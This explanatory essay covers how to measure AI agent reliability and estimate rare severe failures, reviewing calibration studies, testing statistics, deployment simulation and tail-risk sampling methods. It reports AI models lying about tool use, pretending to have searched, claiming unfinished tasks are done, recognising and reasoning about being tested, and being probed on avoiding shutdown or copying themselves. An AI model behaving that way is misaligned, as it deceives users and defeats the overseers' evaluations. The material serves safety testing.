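An unpredictable agent would be easier to use if it reported lower confidence on tasks it had failed. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task, then checked the ratings for calibration and discrimination. Ratings are well calibrated if, for example, the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate successes from failures. It is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

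An agent can have good calibration without good discrimination. If it succeeds on 90% of its tasks and gives every task a 90% chance of success, its calibration is perfect but its discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance. The shop can predict how many refunds will go wrong but not which ones, so it can't use the ratings to decide which to send to a clerk.

Calibration has clearly improved. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.33, GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.89. Discrimination also rose across these three models, from 0.41 to 0.57 to 0.72. The study reports that discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but it fell in Google's newest models.

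| | Calibration on GAIA | Discrimination on GAIA | Calibration on τ-bench | Discrimination on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest success rate of all 15 models on GAIA, but its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates the two, showed no clear improvement on GAIA across all the models and declined in some of the newest. The discrimination scores on τ-bench are less certain, since GPT-5.5's 0.72 is based on only 16 failed runs.

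The study's overall measure of predictability, the Brier score, can be high despite this weakness. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent with GPT-5.5's success rate on τ-bench would score 0.84, the same as GPT-5.5 itself, by reporting 79.5% confidence on every task. Claude 3 Haiku could also have scored 0.84 by reporting 20.5% confidence on every task, but it was so overconfident that it scored 0.38. Newer models have therefore become much better at estimating their average success rate, which is useful for budgeting but doesn't identify which tasks will fail.

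These ratings are also only one way to measure confidence. A reviewer of the study's preprint on PREreview, a site for open reviews, objected that rewording the question can change the confidence a model reports. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-ratings because customers of the leading models usually can't see the models' internal probabilities. A shop might predict failures better by training a separate program to do it.

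### Has overall reliability improved?

The study's main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while capability improved rapidly. On τ-bench, the overall score rose from 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5. On GAIA, all 15 models scored between 0.69 and 0.85, with GPT-5.5 at 0.79.

Whether these gains are small depends on how you read the reliability scale, because an agent that fails most tasks can still score well above zero. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.70 while failing four tasks in five. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 closed almost two thirds of the gap between Claude 3 Haiku's reliability score and a perfect one, and its failure rate was about three quarters lower, so reliability lagged only slightly behind task success. It lagged further on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 closed only a third of the gap while failing less than half as often.

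The PREreview reviewer pointed out that an equally weighted average suits some jobs badly and would count the same property twice if metrics are correlated. A shop cares more about whether a refund is right than whether each one costs the same to process, but the consistency score gives both equal weight. The 0.89 is also not a probability that the agent will work. In engineering, reliability usually means the chance of running without failure for a stated time under stated conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet defined those conditions for agents. Their score therefore can't be compared with the FAA's limits per flight hour.

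Two tests can't represent all the work that agents do, and the study ran each with only one scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and passes back the results. A better scaffold can raise a model's score a great deal. On CORE-Bench, a test of scientific programming, researchers at Princeton University found that Claude Opus 4.5 performed far better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with their own scaffold. With Claude Code, it scored 77.8% by automatic marking and 95.5% after people checked the grading by hand. An employer should therefore run its own tasks several times on its own set-up rather than rely on a model's published reliability score.

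### How often agents broke the rules

The safety results are the most encouraging part of the study. On τ-bench, GPT-4o checked the record of each run for unauthorised changes, wrong payments, skipped identity checks and similar violations. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its runs, GPT-5.2 in 5% and GPT-5.5 in 6%. GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.60, which gave it a safety score of 0.96 (1 − 0.064 × 0.60), compared with 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund.

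The published scores also put bounds on the number of violations graded most severe. Claude 3 Haiku must have had at least 20 in 78 runs, and GPT-5.5 must have had one or two. Between the two models, failed runs fell from 62 to 16. The most severe violations therefore fell at least tenfold while ordinary failures fell about fourfold, which counts against the claim that better instruction following reduces routine errors more than severe ones.

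That evidence is weaker for recent models. Failed runs fell from 31 with GPT-5.2 to 16 with GPT-5.5, but each model had one or two violations of the highest severity grade. Gemini 3.5 Flash had very few violations, all of low severity. With so few cases, chance could explain the differences. The judge, GPT-4o, may also be wrong. It dates from 2024, and the researchers list their reliance on a model's judgment as a limitation. And a violation with the highest grade may be only an overpayment to one customer, which is far less severe than paying several thousand customers twice.

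The safety scale gives severe failures little extra weight. The worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, while in the refund example a severe failure costs 100,000 times as much as a routine one. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their average because averaging could hide the harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. That agent would still score 0.99 on their separate safety scale.

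## How much testing does it take to show that a severe failure is rare?

To run its refund agent without a reviewer, the shop needs evidence that severe failures happen less than once in 1.25 million tasks. The obvious evidence is a long test with no severe failures, and a short calculation shows how long the test must be.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails severely on a share p of its tasks, and that the tasks are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of completing one task safely is 1 − p, and the chance of completing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. After n clean runs, a tester can work out the failure rate at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

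(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in 20 tests of n trials would have no failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that.

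| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 200 refunds a month |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.3% | 3 weeks |
| 250 | 1.2% | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5 months |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 62 years |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,250 years |
| 3.75 million | 1 in 1.25 million | 1,560 years |

A payment company that handles 200,000 refunds a day would reach 3.75 million in 19 days. But if it ran the test on live refunds and the agent failed severely once in 50,000, the company would have about 75 severe failures during the test. To prevent them, it needs either to use simulated refunds or to have a reviewer stop the bad refunds before they go out.

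A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and a second raises it to 6.3/n. A company that saw one severe failure would need about 5.9 million runs in all to support the claim of 1 in 1.25 million. The agent must also be much safer than claimed to have a good chance of finishing the test without a severe failure. If its true rate is exactly 1 in 1.25 million, it has a 5% chance of completing 3.75 million runs without one, compared with 74% if it is ten times safer.

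### When a clean record proves less

The calculation treats every run as new evidence, which it often isn't. Suppose a tester runs 300 different requests ten times each and sees no severe failure. If failures occur at random, the bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If they depend entirely on the request, the nine repeats add nothing and the bound is 3/300, or 1%. Real agents are somewhere in between. GPT-5.5, for example, solved most of its airline tasks every time but a few only sometimes. Runs on the same day also share the same conditions, so a thousand refunds made while the payment system works don't show what the agent would do during an outage, when all of them might go wrong together.

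Test tasks also have to resemble the real ones. If one request in 10,000 meets a payment error, and the agent always responds by rerunning the day's batch, a test in which the simulated payment service never returns an error will miss the problem, even over ten million requests. The agent could then pay thousands of customers twice in its first month of live work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about conventional programs in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Engineers can measure a program's reliability only in a particular environment, and the same operating system may be far more reliable at one site than at another. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

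If the grader notices only a share s of the failures, the chance of a clean record is (1 − sp)^n and the bound becomes 3/(sn). Missing one failure in ten raises the bound by only 11%. But if the grader never notices a certain type of failure, which is the more serious problem, s is zero for that type and no number of clean runs puts an upper limit on its rate.

Finally, the result applies only to the system tested. Shops rewrite prompts and add tools, and developers replace models. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system. They thought full confidence could return only after the repaired program had run for a long time without failure. If the shop changes its prompt after a severe failure, it should restart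 the count.

Each repair also improves reliability less as testing goes on, because common faults show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

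### Why testing alone can't establish ultra-high reliability

Aviation engineers faced these limits long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for flight software, at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years.

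The two NASA researchers also examined ways around the problem. One is to find and fix bugs, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extend the trend to the required level. They tried this with data on six programs. Even if the trend held until the failure rate reached that level, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate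 tend to fail on the same ones.

Testers also cannot establish that versions fail independently by watching for joint failures. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. A shop would make the same mistake if it had a second model check the refund agent's work and multiplied the two failure rates.

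Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should expect after watching it run for a time t₀ without failure. The chance that it survives a further time t is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. Raising that chance to 95% takes a failure-free record 19 times as long as the period ahead. A shop that wants this confidence about the next year therefore needs 19 years' worth of refunds without a severe failure. At 200 refunds a month, that is about 46,000, far fewer than the 3.75 million in the table, because the shop only needs confidence about its own next 2,400 refunds. If it handled ten times as many refunds, it would need to test ten times as many.

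An observer with good reasons to trust the program could start with a more favourable opinion of it. But to believe in a median time to failure of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing, the observer must have more or less believed it before testing began. A developer's track record is too short to justify that belief. If a method has produced n successful systems in a row and the observer had no earlier opinion of the method, the expected chance that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five successes.

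These results rule out less testing for AI agents than the word "infeasibility" suggests. At 100 refunds an hour, the refund agent's break-even rate is 8 × 10⁻⁵ severe failures per hour, in the range Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. They also noted an exception for systems that handle inputs slowly in use but quickly in a test. A similar exception can apply to an agent, because it is cheap to run many copies at once. A hundred copies, each working at 100 refunds an hour, could finish 3.75 million simulated refunds in 16 days.

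The harder part is writing millions of realistic requests and grading the results. At the $2 the shop pays per check, having people read every result would cost $7.5 million. The number of runs needed also grows with the cost of a failure. If a severe failure cost $2 billion instead of $2 million, the break-even rate would be 1 in 1.25 billion tasks and the test would need 3.75 billion clean runs.

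Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on software to that degree. They pointed to guidelines in the British nuclear industry, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had performed. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability. For the shop, a payment system that refuses large transfers would be such a mechanism, and engineers can test it far more easily than an agent.

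### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

Driving is a useful comparison because the severe failure is easy to define and human drivers provide a benchmark. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that they meet that benchmark. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

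That is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, since the relative error of a count x is about 1.96/√x. At human drivers' death rate, 96 deaths would be expected in 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would take about 400 years to drive. Safer cars would have to be tested for even longer, because deaths would be rarer.

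Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. It had been in 11 crashes, two of which injured someone and none of which killed anyone. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times the rate for human drivers. The record was better evidence about common events. Another team's comparison suggested that the cars might have fewer crashes with only property damage, but the fleet had driven too few miles to draw conclusions about injuries or deaths.

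The rarer the event, the more driving it takes to compare driverless cars with human drivers. In 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 77 reported injuries and one death. If driverless cars caused 40 injuries over that distance, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But if they caused no deaths, that would be weak evidence that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because human drivers would also cause none about one time in three.

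A fall in injuries would suggest a fall in deaths if the same mistakes caused both, but a self-driving car could avoid the small collisions that people have in traffic and still, very occasionally, fail to recognise a lorry across the road. The injury figures can't rule this out, just as a fall in the refund agent's routine errors can't show that it has stopped rerunning batches.

Even the injury comparison needs care. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes, so a company that records every incident could look worse than it is. Driving only in good weather could make a company look better than it is. Still, driving has public records of human failures, while employers rarely have comparable records for office work, such as how often their clerks pay a whole batch twice.

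### Testing a new model on old conversations

OpenAI has developed a method called Deployment Simulation that tackles the problem of unrepresentative tests. It runs a new model on conversations that people had with an earlier one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations. Keep everything in each conversation up to that message and delete what follows.
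2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader, count how often each kind of misbehavior occurs, and record the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The last step, which is unusual in safety testing, lets the developer check whether the forecast was right. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including inventing facts, lying about the use of tools and helping with violent crime. The data came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

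### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean test record is weak evidence of how it behaves at work, however many runs the tester adds. Replaying real conversations should make a test harder to recognise, and Williams and colleagues checked whether it does. They gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to classify each as a test or as real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from six groups of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations, about the same as the 5.4% for real ones. It seemed to rely mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

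A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment in 27% of runs on tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals its developers don't want. The rate was 1.2% on tests for cheating, zero on tests of ability and 0.018% in real conversations. The 27% is an average across different scheming tests. The rate was 44% in one that invites the model to sabotage a safety evaluation and zero in several others.

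Reasoning about oversight more broadly, such as what a grader would reward, was more common. It appeared in 62% of runs on the scheming tests and 76% on the cheating tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A separate AI monitor rated how much this reasoning affected the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 51 for the scheming tests, 73 for the cheating tests and below 0.1 for real conversations.

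This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 recognises conventional tests and some evidence that doing so changes its behavior. It doesn't show how much the behavior changes, because the tasks differed and another model judged the influence. To measure that, researchers would need to run the same task with and without the signs of a test. The change could also go in either direction. A model that suspects a test might take more care to obey the rules, or it might delete a database because it assumes the data is fake.

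### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The company puts the largest errors at roughly ten times that. The worst for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and pretends to have run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2.

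The simulation predicted whether misbehavior would rise or fall better than OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that earlier models had failed on. Among kinds of banned content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the existing test in 7 (54%). When smaller changes are included, the simulation's lead is much narrower, at 20 correct out of 27 compared with 16.

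Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, the researchers registered the hypothesis that their simulation would forecast rates of misbehavior better than assuming no change from the previous model. The results did not support it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was no better. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8 of 11 cases. A developer learns most from a forecast in those cases, but can't know in advance which they will be.

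For unsupervised work, the direction of a forecast's error matters as well as its size, because an employer who relied on a forecast that was too low would remove the reviewer too early. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low for 12 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior and too high for seven. For example, the model stated things it had reason to think false 322 times per 100,000 replies, while the forecast was 127.

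The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between their test system and the live one. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates should have matched real use but often didn't. They estimate that without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less over these months, but they could matter more if a new tool changes how people use the model.

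### Coding agents and public data

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots, because what an agent does next depends on what its tools return. OpenAI can't let an untested model act on live systems to find out whether it would damage them, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They started from about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with its coding agent, and gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

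To measure how realistic the simulations were, they showed a third model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick out the real one. It mistook simulations made without the extra material for the real record 11.6% of the time. With all of the material, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they simulated GPT-5.4 using its own past work, the rates of misbehavior were also close to the real ones.

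That comparison has the same model on both sides, so it tests the simulator rather than forecasts for a new model. The researchers also acknowledge that the original record helps less when the new model takes a different path from the old one. Severe failures are likely to involve a different path. For example, if no earlier agent ever reran a batch of payments, the simulator has no example of what happens next.

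Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts of misbehavior rates from about 100,000 of these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less and were right 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

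The public data worked worst for the behavior that matters most to people who use agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found errors about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehavior linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. WildChat has few examples of such work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

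### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If each refund took only one message, the simulation could detect an agent that fails severely once in 50,000 tasks. Even then, it could not confirm that another agent had reached the break-even rate of 1 in 1.25 million. The simulation could therefore give the shop a reason to keep its reviewer, but not enough evidence to remove her.

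A new kind of failure has to be even more common for the search to find it reliably. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4. By the rule of three, that would give a bound of about 1 in 233,000 for a failure that the grader always catches. But they assumed that their automatic search would notice a new kind of misbehavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, they could rule out only new kinds that occur more than once in about 35,000 conversations.

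A larger sample lowers these limits only in proportion to its size. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the researchers note, a simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of containing it. They suggest stratified sampling, which here means choosing more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for that choice. This would still miss a failure that arises from a new tool or ability if the model has no occasion to use it in the old conversations.

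## Can rare failures be predicted from a small number of tests?

Counting failures discards much of the information a test could provide, because a run that ends well counts as a pass whether the agent was never close to a severe failure or avoided one by luck. A language model picks each token, a short piece of text, partly at random, so a request that has gone well in every test may still have a small probability of ending badly. If testers could estimate that probability, they could measure the risk of failures that are too rare to appear in their tests.

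Wu and Hilton (2024) were the first to define this problem precisely for language models, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. A method has to estimate what share of prompts from a given source lead to bad output, as judged by a yes-or-no test, using too few runs to count it directly. They used tiny models and defined the bad output as one particular next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random prompts and picked tokens that it chose between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. Each method was then limited to about 65,000 runs, in which random testing would almost never produce the target token. Methods that searched for risky prompts and corrected for the bias this introduced did best, followed by methods that extrapolated from the model's internal numbers. Both did better than random testing.

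### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Suppose the refund shop tests 1,000 customer requests without a severe failure. Some of those requests were still riskier than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment. Their procedure has four steps:

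1. Estimate the failure probability p of each prompt in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of prompts scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert the result back into a probability.

The answer, Q(n), is the failure probability that only one prompt in n reaches, and it serves as the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts. Rearranging the line gives

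−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore shrinks −ln Q(n) by the same proportion. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and the researchers assume the one that makes this line straight.

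In the invented example below, the shop measures the first two rows and the formula supplies the rest.

| Number of requests | Failure probability of the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 18 |

If the pattern held, the riskiest 1% of requests would alone cause about one severe failure per 180,000 tasks, seven times the break-even rate of one per 1.25 million. More than half of that risk would come from the riskiest 0.1% of requests, and the shop's test would have included about one request from that group.

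Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous substances. For each one, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. They measured the probability that each of four Anthropic models would give a particular harmful reply to each prompt, fitted the line to a small part of the data and checked the forecast against the rest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

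Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. For the average to be that high, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

The direction of the errors is more reassuring, because Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a log-normal curve fitted to all the prompts in the test. The log-normal fit does worse because it relies on typical prompts, which provide little information about the most dangerous ones.

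The same data can forecast the chance that at least one of n prompts gets a bad reply, if the model answers each once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause one. If 100,000 prompts are each run once, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Forecasts of this chance based on 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

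One experiment is closer to how companies set up agents. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used small tests in which no set of instructions made the model more likely than not to pick the bad option. From these, they forecast the highest probability of a bad choice in the larger set, with an average error of 14 percentage points. Such forecasts are a useful warning, but a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it does with a real payment system.

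The method's main assumption is that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, so the fitted line can't account for situations the test left out, such as a payment outage. The forecast also depends heavily on which ten prompts happen to be riskiest in the test. Nobody has checked the forecasts for deployments more than about 1,000 times larger than the test, because that would require millions of prompts.

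Testing a small number of prompts can also require many runs. To measure a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 by repetition, the shop would have to run each request tens of thousands of times, which is tens of millions of runs for 1,000 requests. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the model's probability of producing one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass. That method doesn't work for an agent that can ruin a batch of payments in many different ways.

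### Testing a copy that fails more often

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of runs with importance sampling, a standard way to estimate a rare event's probability. They make a modified copy of the model that gives bad replies more often, collect replies from the copy, and then correct for the modification. If the copy produces k replies, the estimate for the original model is

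P ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if reply xᵢ is bad and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would write that reply, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the copy would. A bad reply that the copy is 5,000 times as likely to write as the original therefore counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

Suppose the refund agent reruns the day's payments in one run in 50,000 and a modified copy does so in one run in ten. The copy would fail about 50 times in 500 runs. If each failure has a weight of 1/5,000, the estimate is 50 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 50,000, which is the original agent's failure rate. The shop would need about 2.5 million runs of the original agent to see 50 failures.

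Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on five small models with publicly downloadable parameters, using 313 harmful requests that contained no tricks to get around the models' safeguards. The method matched the results of direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

The table compares two directly counted results for each model. The first is the share of requests that got a harmful reply when the model answered once, always choosing its most likely next token. The second is the share that got at least one harmful reply in 10,000 random attempts.

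| Model | One reply | At least one in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% is the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply in 10,000 attempts, not the share of replies that were harmful. A request that gets a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of being counted. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each request is tried once, but not when each is tried 10,000 times.

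Another model judged the replies, and its errors could inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful reply even if the tested model never wrote any. But the judge flagged replies to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so if it made such errors equally often for every model, they could explain only a small part of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%.

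### Harmless rewording

The researchers also had xAI's Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% for the riskiest of the 25 rewordings, which asked for the leading method to encourage such views.

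The example compares the original with the worst of 25 versions, so most rewordings had a smaller effect. The lowest estimates are also uncertain, because the researchers' direct counts used 10,000 replies, too few to confirm a probability much below 1 in 10,000. The high estimates are better supported, because harmful replies appeared after fewer attempts when the researchers sampled the original models on the rewordings with the highest estimates.

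An ordinary test could easily miss such a change. If new wording raised an agent's chance of a severe failure from 1 in 8 million to 1 in 1,000, its success rate would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. On the simulated airline tasks in the Princeton study, rewording requests did not lower GPT-5.5's success rate, but that result doesn't show that its rate of rare failures is equally stable.

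For the shop, this means that one carefully tested version of a request is a poor guide to the many versions that customers will send. Angell and colleagues therefore estimate the risk over a range of wordings. If a share F of test prompts have a failure probability no higher than some limit, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the limit is

1 − Fⁿ

If 1% of test prompts exceed the limit, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will. The researchers used 30% of their 7,725 reworded prompts to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But this was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts versions of almost every question in both parts.

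### Failures that the copy doesn't make

Importance sampling relies on the modified copy failing in the same ways as the original. Suppose the refund agent can pay thousands of customers twice either by rerunning the day's batch or by restoring an old list of payments, and each happens once in 50,000 runs. The modified copy reruns the batch in one run in ten but restores the old list only as often as the original does. A test of 500 runs will almost certainly miss the second failure, so the estimate will be half the true risk. In the roughly one test in 100 that catches it, that single failure has a weight of 1, which makes the estimate about 50 times too high.

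Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found the same problem in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write more secure code and then estimated how often it still wrote insecure code. On one programming task, two importance-sampling estimates were too low by a factor of more than 60. The modified model's failures included none of the insecure programs the researchers had found when they counted the real model's failures.

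Their own method combines importance sampling with extrapolation. They modify the model until failures are common enough to count, measure how quickly the failure rate rises as the modification gets stronger, and follow that trend back to the unmodified model. If the logarithm of the failure rate changes at a steady slope s, then

ln P(original) = ln P(modified) − s × d

where d is the size of the modification. A single batch of about 1,000 graded replies supplies both the failure rate and the slope. On the task where importance sampling failed, this estimate was only 31% too high. Of 41 failure rates that the researchers could check by direct counting, some as low as a few in 100,000, it came within a factor of three for 37.

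The trend isn't always steady, however, and one estimate was five times too high. Importance sampling was usually more accurate when the modified model made nearly all the same mistakes as the original. But Reichherzer and colleagues could check this only by comparing the modified model's failures with those they had counted directly, and the method is meant to avoid that counting. A large gap between the two estimates is still a warning that one of them is wrong.

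To avoid missing failures, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to fail more often while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For their simplest events, with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct counting, even with the training of the copy included. With 128 replies from GPT-2, about 95% of estimates were accurate to within a factor of 16.

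Those events were simple, such as whether a chosen token appears in a text of at most 50 tokens. The researchers chose them because the model's token probabilities give the right answer with little computation, so they could check estimates of probabilities far too small to measure by direct counting. No such shortcut exists for determining whether an agent deleted the wrong table. Yang and colleagues also warn that a copy can look reliable on all the failures in a sample but miss others that the sample doesn't contain.

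### Splitting a rare failure into likelier stages

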